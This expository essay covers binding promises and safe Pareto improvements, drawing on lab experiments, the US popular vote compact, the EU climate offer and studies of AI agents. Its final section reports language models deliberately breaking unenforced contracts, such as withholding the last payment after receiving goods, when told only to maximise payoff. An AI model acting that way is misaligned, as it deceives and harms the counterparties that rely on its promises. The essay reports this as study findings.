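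The adviser wants the client to choose 0 in both states, so she learns nothing from his advice. She expects a payoff of 2 from choosing 0 and 1 from choosing 1, so she chooses 0. The adviser gets 4 and the client gets 2, for a total of 6.

Now both can commit simultaneously, before either knows the state, to transfer or destroy some of their own payoff in certain outcomes. In one equilibrium, the adviser commits to destroy 5, and the client 12, if the client chooses 0 in state R. The adviser then prefers 1 in state R, so he gives honest advice and she follows it. Neither destroys anything, but the adviser gets 2 on average and the client gets 3, so the total falls to 5.

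The adviser accepts this because the client would stop believing his advice if he changed his commitment. If she always chose 0, she would then lose 12 half the time, so she would always choose 1, and he would get 0. He would have to pay her 5 on average to make her choose 0, and that choice is worth only 4 to him. If the client dropped her own commitment, she would also stop relying on the advice, choose 0 and get 2 instead of 3.

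The loss is not certain, because the same game with payment promises also has an equilibrium with a total of 6. If the adviser commits first and the client sees his commitment before making hers, the total never falls below what the best fixed choice would yield, which is 6 in this example. If the client commits first, games of this kind always have an efficient equilibrium, but they may also have equilibria that are worse than those of the original game.

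### Improvements that are safe under any equilibrium

The remedies so far require players to agree on an outcome, which they may be unable to do. In the first game of Chicken, they could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each player 2.5 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects 4 and rejects the coin toss. A player who privately expects less may also pretend to expect 4 to get a better deal.

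Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, look for agreements that avoid this problem. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off, however the players would have played the original. To show that a change is safe, they make two assumptions about how people play:

- **Dominated moves:** players never use a strictly dominated move, and removing it does not affect how they play the rest.
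- **Identical structure:** if two games without dominated moves have the same structure, people play them alike.

Two games have the same structure if each player's moves in one can be paired with his moves in the other so that each of his payoffs v becomes mv + b, where m is positive. The numbers m and b may differ between players. This rescaling, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, never changes which of a player's strategies is best for him.

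In the prisoner's dilemma, a joint and binding agreement not to play Defect is a safe improvement. If players don't play dominated moves, they both defect without the agreement and get 1 each. With it, they get 3 each.

### Alice gives up loopholes

Alice, the contract lawyer who promised her friends not to hide loopholes, provides a less obvious case. She and Bob each make a low, medium or high demand, and Bob also chooses between a simple contract and a more flexible complicated one. Without the promise, Alice adds loopholes and Bob insists on a simple contract. With it, he can accept a complicated one. This table shows how the payoffs change, with Alice's first:

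| | Bob demands little | Bob demands a medium amount | Bob demands a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands little** | 3, 3 → 4, 4 | 3, 4 → 4, 5 | 2, 6 → 3, 7 |
| **Alice demands a medium amount** | 4, 3 → 5, 4 | 4, 4 → 5, 5 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |
| **Alice demands a lot** | 6, 2 → 7, 3 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |

The game has three equilibria without randomisation, and Alice and Bob may disagree about which one they would reach, or reach none of them. But every payoff rises by 1, so the two games have the same structure. If Alice and Bob would have settled on medium demands before, they will do so now and get 5 each instead of 4. If they would both have demanded a lot, they will still fail to agree, but they will get 2 each instead of 1.

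The example depends on Bob switching to a complicated contract. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's published payoffs, he gets the same from both kinds of contract once the loopholes are gone, so he needs at least a slight preference for the complicated one. If he stayed with the simple one, Alice would get 1 less than before in every cell of the payoff table.

### Testing a promise

To test whether a promise is safe, Sauerberg and Oesterheld repeatedly remove strictly dominated moves from the game with the promise and from the game without it, until none are left. Under the two assumptions, the promise is safe in exactly two cases. In the first, the remaining games have the same structure, no outcome with the promise is worse for anyone than its counterpart without it, and at least one is better for somebody. In the second, every remaining outcome with the promise is at least as good for everyone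 as every remaining outcome without it, and strictly better than at least one of them. Alice's promise falls under the first case, and the agreement in the prisoner's dilemma falls under the second.

The test can be hard to apply. Even if one player gives up only a single move, checking whether the promise is safe is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical except for the names of their points. Computer scientists know no fast method that always solves this problem, although they doubt that it is NP-complete. Deciding whether a game allows any safe promise of this kind is NP-complete, even if only one of two players makes promises. This requires finding a copy of the old game, with better payoffs, inside the larger one.

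### Sending a representative with other goals

Many games have no safe promise of this kind. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two countries both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand it or refrain, and can raise an army or not. A country without an army does badly against one that has an army, so both arm:

| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
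| **Country 1 demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1 refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country had an army, the payoffs would be the same, except that if both made demands, each would get 1 instead of going to war and getting −3. Demanding would then be dominant, so if the countries agreed not to arm, both would demand and each would get 1. A country that would otherwise have got 2 would be worse off, so the agreement is not safe.

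In Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution, each country sends a representative with orders not to arm and to treat two clashing demands as if they were worth −3. Each country gives these orders only if the other does too. The representatives face a game with the same structure as the original, so they should play it the same way. The outcome changes only if there would have been a war, and in that case each country gets 1. They prove that players who submit programs that read each other can reach any safe improvement of this kind in an equilibrium, as long as the original game would give each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on him.

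*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies a version of this idea to AI agents that bargain for people. The agent treats a substitute threat as seriously as the original, so someone who wants to threaten it can use the less harmful substitute. Unlike a commitment never to give in, this does not hurt the threatener, but it works only if the threatener believes the agent really cares about the substitute.

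### A game played on paper

Token games avoid the need to know anyone's motives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine two countries that dispute a newly ice-free seaway. Each claims either the disputed part or the full passage, including the other's waters, and backs its claim with either its navy or an announcement. Claiming the full passage is strictly dominated, because a country that does so alone meets international outrage. That leaves this game:

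| | Country 2 announces | Country 2 sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Country 1 sends its navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If each country expects to get 5, no agreement on a single outcome can satisfy both, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. But they can agree to play on paper first. Each writes "announce" or "navy" on a slip, they reveal the slips together, and a public lottery then decides what they really do. They choose the odds so that each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2:

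| | Country 2 writes "announce" | Country 2 writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 writes "announce"** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **Country 1 writes "navy"** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

The countries can reach the payoffs of 5 and 2 by using the dominated moves. If both claim the full passage and only country 1 sends its navy, country 1 gets 8 and country 2 gets −1. If only country 2 sends its navy, the payoffs are reversed. Choosing the first outcome with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 gives them averages of 5 and 2. To reach −4 each, they toss a coin between both announcing the smaller claim, which gives each country 2, and a naval clash over that claim, which gives each −10.

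The countries keep a real chance of a clash because replacing it with a harmless 3.2 each would make writing "navy" better whatever the other country wrote. Both would write it, and a country that would have got 5 would get 3.2. With the odds above, as in the earlier game, "navy" is the better choice only if the other country chooses it with a probability below 3/13.

The method does not work for the first game of Chicken. No outcome improves on 4, 1 or 1, 4 for both drivers at once, so a safe change would have to leave payoffs of 4 and 1 unchanged. The only rule of the form mv + b that does this leaves every payoff unchanged, including those from the crash.

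Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, extend token games by letting players destroy payoffs, pay each other or trade with an outsider. In their tests on randomly generated games, these options, especially payments, made safe improvements considerably more common and larger. When players can trade with an outsider, safe improvements exist in almost every game in which the total payoff varies between outcomes.

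For example, suppose that payoffs in Chicken are money, and that the drivers write "swerve" or "straight" on slips and then both swerve, which always earns a total of 6. Each driver takes what he would have earned if both had driven as they wrote, and an outsider gets the remainder, which is 0 if both wrote "swerve", 1 if only one wrote "straight", and 6 if both did. If the outsider thinks that each driver writes "straight" half the time, the right to the remainder is worth 2 to him. He pays the drivers 2 in advance, and they split it, so each ends up with 1 more than he would have earned on the road, whatever they wrote. The outsider must trust that the drivers have not secretly agreed to write "swerve".

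### How safe are the two assumptions?

Theorists have rarely questioned the removal of dominated moves, but Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that removing them becomes implausible if the players or their representatives can make further commitments or will meet again. A country may then be able to use a dominated move as a threat, just as two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can cooperate even though cooperation is dominated in a single round.

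The assumption about identical structure is more controversial, because people also respond to names and settings. Schelling's strangers in New York would no longer find each other at Grand Central Station if someone replaced the meeting places with numbers. A government that would hesitate to send real ships might write "navy" on a slip without much thought. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should count as part of the game, so the two games are not identical. The reply is consistent, but it leaves fewer cases in which one can be sure that an improvement is safe. They also concede that in Chicken, an arrangement that removes the danger may also remove the reward, since the winner's friends admire him for risking a crash.

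Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider the objection that, because both countries in their desert example are in the same position, one might expect them to play the only equilibrium in which they behave alike. In that equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.75, so they could simply agree on an outcome that gives each of them 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity, and that in many games it is not clear which equilibrium people should play.

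They also show that their two assumptions are consistent with each other. Players would satisfy both if each had a book with one page for every possible structure of a game without dominated moves, and always played the move listed on the page for the game he faced. Experiments would be needed to test whether real players behave as if they had such a book.

Players may not need the assumption about structure if they can show what they would have done. In DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, the players submit programs that read each other. If the programs' original choices would lead to an inefficient outcome, such as a crash, the programs replace it with one that is better for both players. One worry is that a player who expects a milder result than a crash will submit a tougher program.

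Even if both assumptions hold, the players may have several safe improvements available and may disagree about which to adopt. The two drivers could split the outsider's 2 points in any proportion, and each could commit to demanding nearly all of them.

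## What happens when people, states and AI agents can bind themselves?

People misjudge offers and refuse them out of annoyance, unlike the drivers in the last example, so the theory's predictions about binding promises need to be tested on real players.

### Offers of payment in the laboratory

James Andreoni and Hal Varian published the first experiment on binding offers before a prisoner's dilemma in 1999. Each player first named an amount that he would pay the other for cooperating. Both saw the offers and then chose their moves, knowing that the payments would follow. The game had these payoffs:

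| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
| **Row defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

In one prisoner's dilemma, Row gains 3 by defecting and Column gains 4, whatever the other does. If Row offers to pay Column 5 for cooperating and Column offers Row 4, each instead gains 1 by cooperating, whatever the other does. When both cooperate, Row gets 5 and Column gets 8, compared with 3 and 4 when both defect. In theory, these offers should raise cooperation from zero to 100 per cent. It actually rose from 26 to 50 per cent, according to *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005 working paper, published in a journal in 2007).

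Charness and colleagues then tried a harder case, in which suitable offers make cooperation an equilibrium but leave mutual defection as another. This table shows one of their three games before and after Row offers 12 and Column offers 16:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 40, 52 → 44, 48 | 8, 60 → 24, 44 |
| **Row defects** | 52, 8 → 40, 20 | 28, 24 → 28, 24 |

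After the offers, each player wants to do what the other does, as in the stag hunt. At the University of California at Santa Barbara, 144 students each played 25 rounds with changing partners, and two-thirds of the students could make offers.

| | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers |
|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 16% | 54% |
| **Game 2** | 18% | 68% |
| **Game 3** | 11% | 43% |

Offers raised cooperation about fourfold, but players still missed much of the possible gain. In just over half of the 1,200 pairings with offers, the amounts offered could support cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Even in those pairings, both players cooperated only about 45 per cent of the time.

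Part of the trouble was that players offered too little. In theory, a player should offer the least that will work. If Column offers Row exactly 12 in the game above, Row gets 40 whether he cooperates or defects, so he may as well cooperate. But Row can also defect without losing anything, which leaves Column with 32 fewer points. When at least one player offered only this minimum, both players were 32 percentage points less likely to cooperate, other things being equal. Pairs did best when the two offers were identical.

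The experimenters recruited students with high grades or majors in mathematics and science to improve the odds that participants would find the right offers. Less practised players might find them less often.

Binding offers still did far more than talk. In the prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran in Barcelona, announcements led to almost no mutual cooperation. The two experiments used different games and people, so the comparison is rough. *Explicit versus Implicit Contracts for Dividing the Benefits of Cooperation* (Casari and Cason, 2007) compared binding and non-binding promises in the same setting, a partnership in which both partners work and one divides the proceeds. When that partner could promise a bonus that nobody enforced, he paid it about a quarter of the time, and enforceable contracts did far better.

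### Agreements with and without fines

Groups can also enforce their own agreements. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, let group members make agreements, fine each other, or do both. The results below come from a later summary, Ostrom's *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (2002).

Eight people each received 25 tokens per round, which they could invest at a fixed return or put into a shared resource. The resource works like a fishing ground, where each person's catch leaves less for the others. The group earns most if it puts in a total of 36 tokens. In equilibrium each person puts in 8, for a total of 64, and the group earns 39 per cent of the most it could.

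| | Share of the possible gain | After deducting fines and fees | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No talk, no fines** | 21% | – | – |
| **One discussion** | 55% | – | 25% |
| **Discussion before every round** | 73% | – | 13% |
| **Fines, no talk** | 37% | 9% | – |
| **One discussion, fines set by the experimenters** | 85% | 67% | – |
| **Discussion, fines chosen by the group** | 93% | 90% | 4% |

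A single discussion raised the net gain by 34 points, to 55 per cent, and adding fines raised it by another 12, to 67 per cent. Groups that had fines but no discussion did worse than groups that had neither. People fined heavy users, but some also fined light users whom they suspected of fining them.

Backward induction implies that selfish players would never pay to fine anyone in a game with a fixed number of rounds. The participants did pay, so their agreements had a means of enforcement that the theory rules out.

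Fines may explain only part of the impressive result in the last row, because people who trust each other may be more willing to adopt them. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports that four of six groups of experienced participants chose to set their own fines. The other two reached 56 per cent of the possible gain and broke their agreements 42 per cent of the time. Some of the 1998 figures differ from those of 2002 (for example, 62 instead of 73 per cent for repeated discussion), though the treatments rank in the same order. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether fines help at all once people can talk.

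Enforcement adds less when people are less tempted to break an agreement. When each person had only 10 tokens and could do less damage, discussion before every round was enough to bring groups to 99 per cent.

### A compact among American states

States have to build their own enforcement too, and one group of US states has written an unusually exact conditional promise. In a US presidential election, the states and the District of Columbia appoint 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 of their votes to win. Nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins that state, so a candidate can become president with fewer votes nationwide than his opponent, as happened in 2000 and 2016.

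Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member promises to give its electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the members together hold at least 270 electoral votes. A state that did this alone might give its electors to a candidate its own voters had rejected, and that candidate might still lose. Once the members hold 270, the national winner becomes president. Until then, members appoint their electors as before, so a state risks nothing by joining early.

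The condition also avoids the circularity in the examples of the two shops and the two contracts. The trigger counts the states that have passed the compact into law, not those bound by it, so anybody can check the count and it never depends on its own result.

Maryland was the first state to join the compact, in 2007. When Maine joined in April 2024, the members were seventeen states and the District of Columbia, all of which the Democratic candidate had carried in 2020. Together they held 209 electoral votes, 61 short of the threshold. The threshold protects a state that wants the national vote to decide from acting alone, but it gives a state that prefers the present system no reason to join. Under that system, closely contested states attract most of the campaigning, and Republicans won the presidency in 2000 and 2016 while losing the national vote.

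If the compact took effect, a member whose legislature preferred the loser of the national vote could have a strong reason to break it. Suppose the members hold 275 electoral votes, and candidate A wins the national vote but carries no state outside the compact. A then wins by 275 to 263. If one member with 10 votes gave them to candidate B instead, B would win by 273 to 265.

The compact allows members to withdraw, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term takes effect only after the next term has begun. This closes the exit from 20 July until 20 January, when the temptation is greatest. Whether the exit would stay closed is uncertain, because no court has ruled on it:

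- **For:** American courts generally treat a compact between states as a contract that one member can't rewrite alone. In 2023 the Supreme Court did let New Jersey walk out of a compact with New York about policing their port, but that compact had no rule on withdrawal.
- **Against:** The Constitution leaves the manner of appointing electors to each state's legislature. A legislature that wanted to leave in September could argue that its predecessors had no right to sign that power away.

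A 2022 federal law requires states to appoint electors under laws passed before election day, so a legislature could not change the rules after seeing the result. It could still change them before election day in response to opinion polls.

A second doubt is whether the agreement as a whole is valid. The Constitution forbids states to make compacts with each other without the consent of Congress. The Supreme Court has required that consent only for compacts that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government. Supporters say that this one does not. Opponents reply that it takes influence away from the states outside it. If the opponents won in court, the agreement would no longer bind any of its members, even though it looks like law today.

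### Europe's conditional offer

The European Union made a looser conditional promise about greenhouse gases. In 2007 its leaders promised to cut emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered a 30 per cent cut if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The Union repeated the offer around the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 and included it in the pledges that followed in early 2010.

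Other countries did not respond to the offer with the comparable pledges the Union had asked for. The United States, for instance, proposed to cut emissions by about 17 per cent from their 2005 level, which would have put them only about 4 per cent below their 1990 level. The Union never raised its 2020 target to 30 per cent.

The offer left "comparable" and "adequately" undefined, and the Union itself would judge whether others had done enough. A government considering a larger cut could not tell whether it would trigger Europe's extra 10 points, and it also needed several other governments to act with it. By contrast, the state that brings the American compact to 270 electoral votes will know exactly what joining sets off.

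The punishment was also mild. In the folk theorem for conditional promises, players cooperate because refusing leaves them with less. A country that ignored the European offer still enjoyed the benefits of a 20 per cent cut and lost only its share of the benefit from a further 10 percentage points. A harsher threat would have been hard to believe, since the Union wanted to cut its emissions anyway. Its emissions had fallen by more than 30 per cent by 2020, partly because of the pandemic, and in December 2020 its leaders adopted a target of at least 55 per cent by 2030 that did not depend on what other countries did.

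### Software agents that learn to commit

Researchers can use AI agents to test binding promises with perfect enforcement, because the environment itself can carry out whatever the agents agree to. Zhu and colleagues trained agents by trial and error, each to raise its own score. In every round, each agent proposes a move for itself, and all the agents see the proposals before accepting or rejecting the whole set. If everyone accepts, the environment makes the proposed moves; otherwise, each agent chooses its own move freely.

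In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and to accept it when their partner had also proposed it. Without an accepted plan, they always ended up defecting. When a partner kept proposing to defect, an agent defected too. Cooperating only if the partner does is the conditional promise that Kalai and his co-authors had in mind, though these agents do not have to read each other's code.

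The comparison groups show that the power to commit isn't enough by itself. Agents that learned independently, with no way to commit, settled on mutual defection. Agents that could sign binding contracts to pay each other did too, because they failed to find a contract both would accept. A suitable payment would have helped them, as it did the students in Santa Barbara.

In another game, an agent that gives way while the other holds out gets −1, and the other gets 2. Any other combination gives both 0. No agreement about a single round helps both agents, so they get nothing. When Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns giving way, instead of using a lottery as in fight-or-relinquish. Each agent then earns 1 point every two rounds.

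The method also worked with up to ten agents sharing the cost of a common good, where each would rather let the others pay. More than 99 per cent of the joint plans won everyone's agreement, because a single refusal cancels the plan, so an agent can't refuse and still benefit from the others' contributions.

These agents had two advantages over people. They could not break a plan once they had accepted it. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, so in some versions the training also penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than no plan at all. This steered the agents towards the better equilibrium, which real players have to find without such help.

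### Language models that write their own contracts

Language models can negotiate in ordinary words, and the wording of their contracts matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (July 2026) had pairs of models play a board game. Each player crosses a small board of red and blue squares, using one chip of the matching colour for every step. Red has almost only red chips and Blue almost only blue ones. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over.

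The players could always make informal pledges to pay for some of each other's steps, and could then fail to pay. In some games they could also negotiate a binding contract before the first move, of one of two kinds:

- **In code:** a list of squares that each player will pay for, which the game carries out automatically.
- **In words:** the negotiation itself, which another language model reads at every step to decide whether the contract covers it.

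Without contracts, the models failed to keep 32 per cent of their informal pledges on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B, the smallest of the six models. Contracts written in code raised the pairs' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

On the boards where each player needed exactly two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract in code and 46 per cent with a contract in words. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to make informal deals for the rest. Those with a contract in words proposed half as many deals, and when they turned one down, they nearly always cited the contract as a reason for not needing it. They did worse than players with no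 contract because they treated a promise that covered part of what they needed as if it covered everything.

On other boards, Red could reach the goal alone and Blue could not. Contracts in code raised Blue's score by 68 per cent but did not significantly raise Red's. Red could have gained from an unequal exchange. Suppose Red can reach the goal in the minimum six steps. Without a contract, he starts with 16 chips, keeps 10 and scores 70, while Blue scores 0. If each pays for one of the other's steps, Blue also scores 70 and Red gains nothing. If Blue pays for three of Red's steps and Red for one of Blue's, Red scores 80 and Blue 60, both more than without a contract. Yet 49 per cent of the contracts in code on these boards gave each player the same number of squares.

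Red did use his position under a third, simpler kind of contract, in which the players promised each other some of the points for reaching the goal. He finished 7.4 points ahead on average when he made take-it-or-leave-it offers. The models seem to have found it harder to value a list of squares than to bargain.

The six models were all from 2025, and stronger ones were available by the time of the study. Each played only against a copy of itself, and all but one played each board once per type of contract. The results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform against a different one.

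### Do language models keep a contract that nobody enforces?

An August 2026 study by Sajja and colleagues, whose theorems on resolute choice came up earlier, tested newer models. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated contracts for a caterer to supply a customer over eleven weeks, with payments alternating with deliveries. In the harder versions, ingredient prices jump, food spoils and shipments go missing. The contracts are written in plain language, and no court enforces them.

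The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. With no uncertainty, some of their contracts were as good as any that fully honest negotiators could have reached. With a lot of uncertainty, a simple program that makes gradual concessions did better than the models. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that left both sides better off on average than no deal. Across all settings, about 15 per cent of contracts failed that test.

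One reason is that the models made only unconditional promises. A caterer who may lose a shipment can promise one dish, or another of equal value if the first proves impossible. Such clauses would have allowed better contracts at the same risk of failure, but none of the 159 contracts contained one. When told to include them, the models did, but their contracts became hardly any more reliable. The models could write conditional promises but did not work out which conditions would help.

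The researchers then gave the models ready-made contracts and paired them with a program that keeps its side for as long as the other party does. The models' only instruction was to maximise their own payoff. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 per cent of games, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. It earned about 6 per cent more than a customer who complied. As caterers, the three models broke the contract first in 16 to 42 per cent of games. Making the contracts easier to keep did not make the models keep them more often. An analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

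Game theory predicts a breach at exactly this point, but it also predicts that a caterer who foresaw the breach would never start delivering. The program kept delivering because its designers had programmed it to assume the customer would keep the agreement. A customer known to behave like GPT-5.6 Sol would have to pay in advance or find another caterer.

The models were better at defending themselves than at keeping their promises. When they played against a program that never performed, they stopped performing too in at least 89 per cent of the games where it mattered, though Claude Opus 5 lost some money as a caterer before it stopped.

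Instructions changed the models' behaviour a good deal. When the researchers forbade the models to breach first, or told them that they would deal with the same party again, first breaches fell to between 3 and 13 per cent. With both instructions, the customers' earnings fell to about those of a customer who complied. The caterers mostly kept their promises, but earned much less than a program that kept the same contracts.
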